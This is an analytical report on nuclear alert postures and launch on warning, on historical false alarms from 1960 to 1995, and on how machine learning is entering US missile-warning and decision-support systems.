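# De-alerting and ending launch on warning as protection against AI-driven false alarms

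## Alert levels, launch on warning and the minutes they allow

De-alerting means changing nuclear forces, physically or by procedure, so that they take longer to launch after an order to fire. Its supporters worry most that a leader will believe a false report of an attack and launch in response. That could happen because the United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch within minutes and both plan for the option of firing them while the enemy's warheads are still in flight.

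In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) write that machine learning already contributes to many of the systems that carry warnings up to leaders and orders back down, though probably in supporting jobs such as maintenance forecasts and training for now. They estimate that the world had roughly 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which between 2,100 and 2,200, a little over a sixth, were on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all of those belonged to Russia and the United States.

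### Readiness, capability and policy

People who discuss this subject often blur three things that a government can change separately.

A missile on high alert has its warhead attached and a crew standing by to launch it within minutes of an order. Critics call this "hair-trigger" alert.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has detonated. It takes more than ready missiles. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, lists the requirements as early detection of the enemy's strike, a quick decision by the president, and rapid launch by the commanders who hold the weapons. Bruce Blair, whose work supplies much of the public detail on this subject, was a launch officer for US land-based missiles and later worked for nuclear disarmament.

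Policy is what leaders intend and rehearse. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, notes that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information, though waiting might sometimes leave the country worse off. A government could go further and commit to retaliation after detonation, which means firing back only once it has confirmed nuclear explosions.

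A state could adopt that rule and still keep every missile on high alert, but it would retain the capability to launch on warning, and a frightened president could use it. Or a state could remove the warheads from its silo missiles and leave its satellites and radars running, which would end the capability for those missiles while preserving early warning. China, as described below, seems to be building the sensors for launch on warning while it still stores most of its warheads away from its missiles.

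US officials prefer the term "launch under attack" to "launch on warning". Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* defines it as the option to fire US land-based missiles after Russia has launched its missiles but before they destroy their targets, which is the same window as launch on warning. In Russian usage, "launch under attack" can mean firing only after detonations on Russian soil. Russian strategists use a separate phrase, usually translated as a "retaliatory-counter" strike, for firing while the enemy's missiles are in the air. An American and a Russian negotiator who both promised to give up "launch under attack" might therefore be promising different things.

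### Why the option exists

A missile silo has a fixed location, so an accurate warhead can destroy the missile inside it. Many modern missiles carry several warheads, each with its own target, and Kristensen and Korda point out that one such missile can threaten up to ten silos. An attacker could therefore destroy many missiles with a few of its own. The defender must then choose between firing its silo missiles early and possibly losing them. Washington and Moscow have for decades given this as their reason for high alert. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so they are the main example of survivable forces, the weapons a state expects to have left after an enemy's first strike.

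The United States had the equipment to launch on warning before it made the option formal policy. A document collection from the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, traces the idea to officials of the late 1950s and early 1960s. The first large warning radars then gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, enough for a rudimentary capability, and infrared satellites made it more robust in the early 1970s. A second collection (National Security Archive, 2019) includes a 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. Its officers feared that missiles from Soviet submarines would hit the silos, and they suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer". Launch on warning and launch under attack entered the US war plan and official weapons policy under Presidents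 Carter and Reagan.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), US Cold War doctrine held that deterring Moscow required the ability to retaliate even against a massive attack. The primer also reports that some outside analysts think the time pressure could lead to an accidental launch.

### How a warning reaches a president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings up the chain of command and orders down it. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) divide its work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. By some estimates, the US version has more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of it is old, and Davis, whose command runs the US Air Force's bombers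 and land-based missiles, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 that the president relies on NC3 built on Cold War-era architecture.

Two parts of NC3 matter most for false alarms. The early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect and assess missile launches. Decision-support systems are software that summarises the situation, estimates what an adversary is doing, or proposes options to the human who decides.

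A 2011 instruction by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, gives a fairly detailed public account of American warning procedure, though newer rules may have replaced it. Hayes (2026) examines the redacted text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Crews work in three steps. In detection, they pick out a launch or a nuclear explosion from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and interference. In discrimination, they use the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies. In notification, they pass the result to command centres. STRATCOM's officers wrote that they could adjust the balance between catching every launch and reporting things that are not launches, but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

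The main safeguard against a false report is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile from sites such as Clear in Alaska, Cape Cod in Massachusetts and Fylingdales in England. Sunlight reflected off clouds might cause a false infrared detection, but it will not produce a radar echo of an incoming missile.

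This protection works only to the extent that the two sources are independent. A shared error, meaning one fault that misleads several supposedly separate sources, could arise in a computer that processes both streams. Hayes describes a related problem with two warning networks. One warns US forces abroad of short-range missiles, which arrive very quickly, so commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The other warns of an attack on the United States and has to be nearly free of error. Both draw on the same infrared satellites and the same ground station, and Hayes concludes that a failure or bad data there could affect both networks at once.

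Some of the precautions can also be relaxed when tensions rise. In peacetime, an operator in the overseas network must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one.

The US also has satellites that detect nuclear explosions. A policy of retaliating after detonation would rely on those satellites and on the plain evidence of destroyed cities or bases, whereas launch on warning relies on heat and radar tracks.

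### Thirty minutes from a Russian silo

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American sequence minute by minute for an attack by Russian land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The schedule includes NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Russia launches |
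| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume and transmits the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat, the options and their likely casualties, and recommends one |
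| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order, and the Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity against a code |
| 18–20 | The war room transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Missile crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the weapons |
| 22–27 | US silo missiles leave, over five minutes |
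| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

The schedule has no slack, because the last silo missile leaves at minute 27, when the first warhead may land. The president must act on a briefing that takes about one minute. The order of events matters as much as the total time, because officers can notify and brief the president before any radar has confirmed the satellite's report. Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a warning with two types of sensor, still operates, but the radar confirmation can arrive while the president is already deciding.

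Submarines, for their part, start firing only after the first Russian warheads have landed. In practice the rush serves the silo missiles.

Decision time, the minutes a leader has to choose after crews have assessed a warning and before the option to launch on warning is lost, comes out of a simple subtraction:

decision time = flight time − time to detect, assess and brief − time to carry out the order

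Blair's figures give 27 − 10 − 10, or seven minutes. If the first warhead takes the full thirty minutes, the result is ten, which matches the maximum he gave to The Japan Times (2017). The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts similarly estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis also starts from a flight of about thirty minutes, but he thinks that establishing whether an attack is under way, including whether the alarm is false, takes so long that the president has two or three minutes at best.

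Estimates of the final term vary too. A 1975 study for the Air Force's Project RAND, among the Archive's documents, put US missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, a Washington research and advocacy group, allows two minutes for the launch process of a land-based missile and twelve for one on a submarine. These figures measure different intervals, and outsiders cannot time an actual launch. For an attack by ICBMs, the estimates support only a rough range of two to ten minutes for the president, and none of them leaves enough time to send anyone to inspect a suspect sensor.

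### A shorter flight from the sea

Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast reach their targets much sooner than missiles fired from Russia. The difference depends on where the submarine is and what it targets. As an illustration, we can compare the timing of Blair's steps with an assumed flight of fifteen minutes.

The satellite still detects the plume at about minute 1, and the warning teams still give their first judgement at about minute 4. To launch every silo missile before impact, the president would have to give the order by minute 5. On Blair's schedule, officers may not have reached the president by then, and the briefing has not started. To launch even the first missile, the president would have to give the order by minute 10, just as the briefing ends. With the Project RAND figure, the deadline is minute 8. Only NTI's two-minute launch process leaves any time for thought,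 about three minutes, and that assumes the order reaches the crews at once.

On Blair's figures, a flight of twenty minutes or less leaves no decision time if the aim is to save the whole silo force. The radars might help a little, since a missile launched close by comes into their view earlier than one from the other side of the Arctic. The crews could also hurry or skip steps, but those steps catch mistakes.

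A nearby submarine also threatens US command and control, and IDA lists the danger that an enemy might incapacitate it among the reasons for prompt launch. A warhead aimed at Washington could arrive while slower missiles are still on their way to the silos, in which case the president would have to decide before that first warhead landed. Launch on warning also depends on detecting the attack, and Blair expected that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

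Distances in Europe are even shorter. The Independent gives a flight time to London of about six minutes for a ballistic missile launched from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and ten minutes or more for one launched from Russia proper. In Blair's account, the president would still be waiting for the briefing at six minutes.

### Who keeps what posture in 2026

The United States keeps missiles on high alert and retains both the means and the official option to launch on warning. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that it has 1,670 deployed strategic warheads, including weapons at bomber bases. Lewis stresses that the president alone can order their use and that no one can call the order back if the alarm turns out to be false. The silo problem will not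 go away soon. The replacement for the Minuteman III, the current silo missile, has run so late that Kristensen and Korda expect the Minuteman III to serve until at least 2050.

Russia's posture is similar. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that its strategic missiles in silos and on submarines remain on alert with their warheads, ready to launch within minutes. They count about 892 deployed warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles. Russia's government last revised its public deterrence policy in 2024, and the first condition it lists for possible nuclear use is "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. Russia therefore openly claims the right to act on sensor data. Another condition covers reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and similar weapons that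 cross the Russian border, which adds to what a Russian warning crew could get wrong. The policy does not require Russia to use nuclear weapons in either case.

Russian procedure differs from American procedure in one way that matters for false alarms. Kristensen and colleagues cite research that a launch order from President Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. This adds a second person to the decision, but that person would have the same data and the same few minutes. Putin called in December 2024 for keeping Russia's shorter-range nuclear forces on constant alert, but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that the warheads for these forces normally leave storage.

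In its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress" during 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it likens to launch on warning (California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*). Erickson (2025), summarising the report's new disclosures, lists detection of an ICBM within 90 seconds and an alert within three to four minutes, about as fast as the first American confidence report in Blair's schedule. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, the Pentagon also reported that China has large ground radars able to detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away, which would supply the second kind of sensor. The newspaper adds that, according to the same report, Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre in December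 2024.

Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Pentagon analysts believe China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles "very likely intended to support" a counterstrike launched on warning. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China's three new silo fields could hold up to 320 launchers.

A missile in a silo need not carry a warhead, however. Kristensen and Korda think China stores the vast majority of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their launchers and had deployed perhaps 34 at most by January 2026. They also describe its warning system as still under development. Almost all the public evidence comes from the US military. Writing about Russia, Kristensen and colleagues find that the US military tends towards worst-case estimates; five years ago the Pentagon predicted a large growth in Russia's shorter-range arsenal, which has so far not happened. Beijing calls reports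 of a military build-up an effort to "smear and defame China", according to the Taipei Times (2025). Still, silos, fast satellites and practice in firing several missiles together fit launch on warning better than they fit China's older habit of storing its warheads and retaliating later. China will probably gain the capability, but the silos are not enough to tell whether its leaders will rely on it.

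Britain and France keep smaller forces, and neither has missile silos that a first strike could destroy. Britain relies on submarines, with at least one always on patrol, while France has submarines and aircraft. Both countries count towards the world total of warheads on high alert, since missiles on patrolling submarines carry their warheads. But a government whose submarines an enemy cannot find has little reason to fire before confirming an attack, and a prime minister with six minutes' notice could hardly use launch on warning anyway. The two countries show that a state can keep warheads on high alert without depending on launch on warning.

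India and Pakistan keep their nuclear weapons at lower readiness. In their count of the world's nuclear weapons, Kristensen and colleagues think that Pakistan keeps all of its roughly 170 warheads in central storage, separate from its missiles, and that India does the same with its 190, except possibly for a few aboard one submarine that occasionally patrols. Preparing a stored warhead for launch after a warning would take hours or more of physical work, in a region where missile flight times are short. But India has begun to place missiles in sealed canisters and send submarines on patrol, which Kristensen and Korda read as a possible shift towards keeping some warheads on their launchers in peacetime.

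## Past false alarms and what exposed them

In the late 1970s, American warning crews evaluated doubtful signals several times on an ordinary day. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) published the most detailed official count in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after an inquiry for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They describe three levels of telephone conference. A missile display conference linked duty officers at four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's war room, and its alternate in Maryland. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order steps to protect US forces. A missile attack conference would include the president.

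| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences happened either because a sensor had picked up a physical event, often heat that resembled a missile's exhaust, or because a crew had moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings.

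Writing about accidental nuclear war also cites a much larger figure, 20,784 false indications from 1977 to 1984. Hart and Goldwater's count covers only eighteen months of that period, so it cannot confirm the total. But their 3,703 routine conferences amount to about 2,470 a year, or roughly 19,750 over eight years, while conferences about possible threats, extrapolated the same way, would number fewer than 800. The larger figure therefore almost certainly counts routine evaluations. Researchers who use these data to model the probability of accidental war get very different answers depending on which row of the table they use.

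Neither row of display conferences includes errors that began inside a computer or a communications link, although two of the worst alarms began this way. NORAD staff told the senators that such errors happened perhaps two or three times a year, and nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

### The Moon over Greenland, October 1960

The US missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 30 September 1960 and produced its first serious false alarm five days later. The radar sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A missile climbing over the horizon would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and computers would use the two crossings to predict where it would land.

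On 5 October the Moon rose through the lower beam and triggered alarm level five at NORAD, the highest level at the time. The Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* reports that the Moon reached the upper beam twenty minutes later. A missile would cover that gap far faster. The computers never predicted any impact points, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified IDA study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that SAC did too. Neither history records how many minutes the staff took to reach that judgement.

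Popular versions add dramatic details that appear in neither official history. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar signalled an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Time, reviewing a television reconstruction, described staff considering a call to Washington to advise retaliation. Military historians may have had reason to tell the story calmly, but Time also reported that the missing impact points exposed the false alarm.

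No second type of sensor could help in 1960, because the infrared satellites did not yet exist. The crews' only evidence that the alarm was false was an inconsistency in the radar's own output, and the radar was new, with faults nobody had catalogued. After engineers had filtered out the Moon, ADC recorded false alarms from vehicles driving near the radar reflectors and from test equipment. Satellites and their debris then set off both beams at Thule and at the Alaskan radar until July 1961. Engineers fixed each of these problems only after it had caused false alarms.

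### A test scenario on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's operational displays and, automatically, on those of other command centres. The screens showed about 1,400 ballistic missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software simulating an attack for a test of NORAD's computers somehow crossed into the live warning display, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged his staff could not reproduce the failure. Press reports at the time had wrongly blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape.

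Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong, because they could see data straight from the sensors as well as data NORAD had processed. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected nothing from the sea. Both the satellites and the radars were working normally.

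The Pentagon nevertheless convened a threat assessment conference. Brown wrote that its members judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to become confident that no attack was under way. On Blair's schedule, officers would be calling the president or about to brief him by then. Ten fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

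Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had reason to reassure Carter, but he was writing within two weeks of the event, and Carter could check his account. Bomber crews did board their aircraft in June 1980, so later writers may have merged the two events.

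Moscow learned of the alarm from American newspapers, if not sooner. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see American aircraft reacting to a false alarm and raise their own alert. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

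Brown assured Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had removed any chance of a repeat. Four months later, test data was again mistaken for real data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that testers at an unfinished radar site ran a simulation tape and the system matched one simulated target to a real one. The site was not yet in service, and the consequences were minor.

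### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next failure involved a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check its communication lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit changed some of the zeros to twos at random, so the command posts received reports of different attacks. NORAD's officers had no display of their own outgoing messages, so they could not see what the other command posts were asking about.

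Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russian nuclear forces, used declassified documents to reconstruct the sequence in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The fault first appeared on 28 May, when the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the one at the alternate command post showed 9,000 for about as long, but nobody convened a conference.

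At 2:25 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines. NORAD gave an all-clear at 2:28, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. At 2:31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and its duty officer convened a missile display conference two minutes later. Shortly afterwards a display showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

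NORAD judged the data false at 2:40, but the Pentagon officer still moved up to a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at 2:57 and SAC stood down at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

Hart and Goldwater learned from Air Force personnel that crews at all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. The senators accepted the explanation that the duty officer had called the higher conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous. He thinks the crews had enough information to stop much earlier, but their procedures were written on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute and included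 no step for questioning the display.

The alarm nearly reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later described the night to Robert Gates, a future defence secretary, whose memoir the National Security Archive quotes. Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

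The Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the calls better. Odom also wrote about the June conference, saying that he had monitored the call the previous night and found it "eerie". However, the story is second-hand, and Gates published it years later.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time officers did not escalate the alarm to a threat assessment conference. NORAD formally denied an attack within about four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

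NORAD then changed the format of the test message and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. Some doubt remains about the cause. Contractors blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter that testers could not make it fail again, and Podvig points out that stray twos cannot explain displays of 9,000 missiles or of six. The GAO (1985), the auditing office of Congress, reviewed the alarms of these years and blamed lax test procedures as well as a faulty chip.

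### Sunlight over Montana, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system sent a bunker south of Moscow a report of an American missile launch, and then reports of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, had the job of validating such reports before they went to the main warning centre.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed what the satellite probably saw. It watched the US missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the Sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. High clouds above the base could then reflect bright infrared light into the sensor, much like the light from a missile's exhaust. This explanation is an inference, but Soviet behaviour supports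 it. A backup satellite with the same view could have made the same error, and the following year Moscow apparently began to use one in a different orbit, so that at least one satellite would always see the fields from an angle free of reflections.

Petrov doubted the report chiefly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected the United States to start a war with a massive strike. He also knew that the system was new. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, adds that experience had taught him how patchy Soviet early warning was. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches either, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars could give at most fifteen minutes' warning of an attack that took about thirty. In the first several minutes they would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real.

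The satellite was working properly, and procedure pointed towards reporting an attack. Petrov instead told his commanders that the alarm was false before he knew it was, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018). He later recalled that some 23 minutes passed before he could be certain. The General Staff may have received the warning automatically, since he remembered its officers calling him for more information.

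Podvig disputes the popular assumption that Soviet leaders would have launched on warning if Petrov had confirmed the attack. According to Podvig, Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb a strike and then retaliate. In the 1980s they were moving towards an option to fire while an attack was still under way, but even that required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov was also low in the hierarchy. Command centres of the warning force, the air defence forces and the General Staff all stood between him and the political leadership, and any of them could have recognised the error.

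On this view, a confirmed warning could have produced at most a preliminary command. Chatham House describes this as an order that would have unlocked the chain of command and readied it for a launch order.

Podvig's argument makes it unlikely that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. But it depends on what Soviet leaders would have done in an emergency that never came, and Podvig, Forden and their colleagues had earlier described the launch arrangements that night as unclear. A preliminary command would also have removed one barrier to a launch in a year of severe tension, when Moscow feared that a coming NATO exercise might cover a real attack. If Podvig is right, the rule of waiting for detonations did more to prevent nuclear war in 1983 than any single officer did. Russia's present policy gives less assurance that it would wait, because it accepts reliable data on a launch as grounds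 for possible nuclear use.

### A research rocket, January 1995

The condition of Russia's warning network drew wide attention after the Cold War because an error in it could be catastrophic, as Podvig (2003) observes in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*. The best-known incident of that period occurred on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's north-western coast, to study the aurora. No equipment was broken, and a Russian radar detected the rocket correctly, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from a US submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single such missile could have begun a larger attack by blinding Russian radars with a high-altitude explosion.

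Norway had notified other governments weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within several minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

Most of what is publicly known about the Russian side comes from statements by Yeltsin and other officials, and it is hard to judge how close anyone came to considering a launch. Relations with Washington were fairly good, which made a surprise attack implausible. Still, this is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state while it was in progress.

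### Safeguards or luck

Brown found 1979 reassuring because separate warning paths had given officers the basis for a correct decision, people had overridden the computer, and the error had stopped before it could spread. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about 1980 and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. They defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines, since crews had only minutes to escape a real attack and could not fly to their targets without many further orders. The conference counts partly support this view. Over eighteen months, officers dealt with 147 possible threats, took only four events to the second level of conference, and never convened the third.

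After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alarms were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan blames the design of the command system and argues that officials preferred to fault a cheap chip or a careless technician. He adds that the alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Blair thought that the demand for firm confirmation of an attack weakened after launch under attack entered US war plans in the late 1970s. Sweeney quotes Petrov telling the BBC, about the 1983 alarm, that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". Petrov believed that his fellow officers would have reported an attack.

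Sagan's worry about coincidence has some support in the official record. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Had the chip failed that night, officers who checked the sensors behind NORAD's display would have found real missiles in the air. They could still have noticed the mismatch in numbers, but they would have lost the check that most clearly settled the June alarm.

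The evidence supports the official interpretation for quiet periods, when crews could treat an attack as unlikely and the direct sensor feeds showed no attack. The evidence is much weaker for a crisis, because only one of the five alarms, Petrov's, came at a time of acute tension between the superpowers, and he had no second sensor to consult when he made his judgement.

### What time added and what information added

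The five cases differ in what the crews could learn at once and in what they could learn only by waiting.

| Alarm | Evidence against an attack in the first minutes | What waiting added |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | No predicted impact points | An object that took twenty minutes to pass from one beam to the other |
| Test scenario, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Confirmation only |
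| Faulty chip, 1980 | Sensors showed no launches; command posts saw different numbers | Confirmation only |
| Sunlight, 1983 | An attack too small to make sense | Radars that could have seen real warheads, and did not |
| Research rocket, 1995 | A notice that existed but never reached the crews | A track that led away from Russia |

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that independent information can quickly expose errors that arise inside computers. In both cases, crews compared a processed display with data from sensors that the fault had not affected. This took minutes, and hours more would have told them little. The check worked because the direct sensor feeds bypassed NORAD's computers, so it would have failed if a fault had corrupted both paths.

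The second is that time matters most when a sensor has detected something real and the crew has misread it. A clean feed cannot rule out such an alarm, because the object is real. The Norwegian rocket needed several minutes of tracking, and so did the Kuril missiles. The conference on the missiles ended after about five minutes, once officers knew where they would land. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the Oregon coast detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and it was mistaken for a submarine-launched missile. Odom received that call as well, at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

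A government that waited for a detonation would have recognized all of these alarms as false, including the one in June 1980, when a display showed 220 missiles as already landed. In the October alarm, it would have had to wait five minutes longer.

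## AI in missile warning and decision support

The computers behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980 followed instructions that programmers had written, so the engineers who looked for a cause knew what the machines should have done. Developers of machine learning software instead give it many labelled examples, from which it derives its own rules for telling them apart. The developers may be unable to read those rules.

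The US warning system already uses older, rule-based AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 officials and specialists, reports that the United States uses this AI to combine data from several command centres for tactical early warning. The United States is probably exploring machine learning as well. The workshop left open whether the country is considering generative AI.

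Data pass through roughly six steps between a sensor and a leader, and AI could enter at any of them.

| Step | What AI could do | Publicly known US status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a signal | Pick faint heat sources out of a bright background | In use since September 2025, by the contractor's account |
| Classifying it | Separate missiles from sunlight, fires and other sources | Tested and scheduled for 2025; no public confirmation of service |
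| Tracking it | Link successive detections to one object and project its path | In use since September 2025, by the contractor's account |
| Fusing sensors | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture | Rule-based software in use; the Pentagon is seeking a more capable AI system |
| Inferring intent | Estimate who launched, why, and what will follow | Partly covered by the same request; press reports of work on predicting launches |
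| Proposing responses | Draft options and estimate their results | No public evidence of nuclear use |

### Detecting, classifying and tracking

Software on the ground searches images from infrared satellites for points of heat that might be a missile's exhaust. On 23 September 2025, the squadron that does this work at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted new processing software under the FORGE programme. SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote it, advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the software makes the system more sensitive, so crews detect stealthier missiles sooner and track them for longer.

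The Space Force announced the same delivery without mentioning AI. Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, cited improved sensor processing, while Space Operations Command, which runs it, described the new software as faster, more accurate and more automated. SciTec had a product to promote, and "AI/ML" can mean anything from a large neural network to a few thresholds fitted to data. Still, the United States has probably used some form of machine learning to process missile-warning data since that date.

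A more sensitive detector tends to pick up more things that are not missiles, a trade-off STRATCOM's officers described in 2011. Sodders (2023) writes in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, which means about five real events a month. Crews dismiss nearly all the false ones without alarming anybody, so a false track is much less serious than the reports that woke Brzezinski in 1980.

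Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, developed machine-learning software to filter out the false tracks. The software, trained on archived tracks, uses dozens of features, such as speed, motion and altitude, to label each track real or false. Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and none of the real ones. At that rate, crews would have about 43 possible events a day to examine instead of 217.

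The second half of that result is hard to judge because Sodders does not say how many real tracks the trial contained. If real and false tracks appeared in the same proportion as in the monthly traffic, only about 83 of the 100,000 were real. A filter that makes no mistakes in 83 cases could still miss up to 3.5 per cent of real missiles, within the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. The developers may have added more real tracks.

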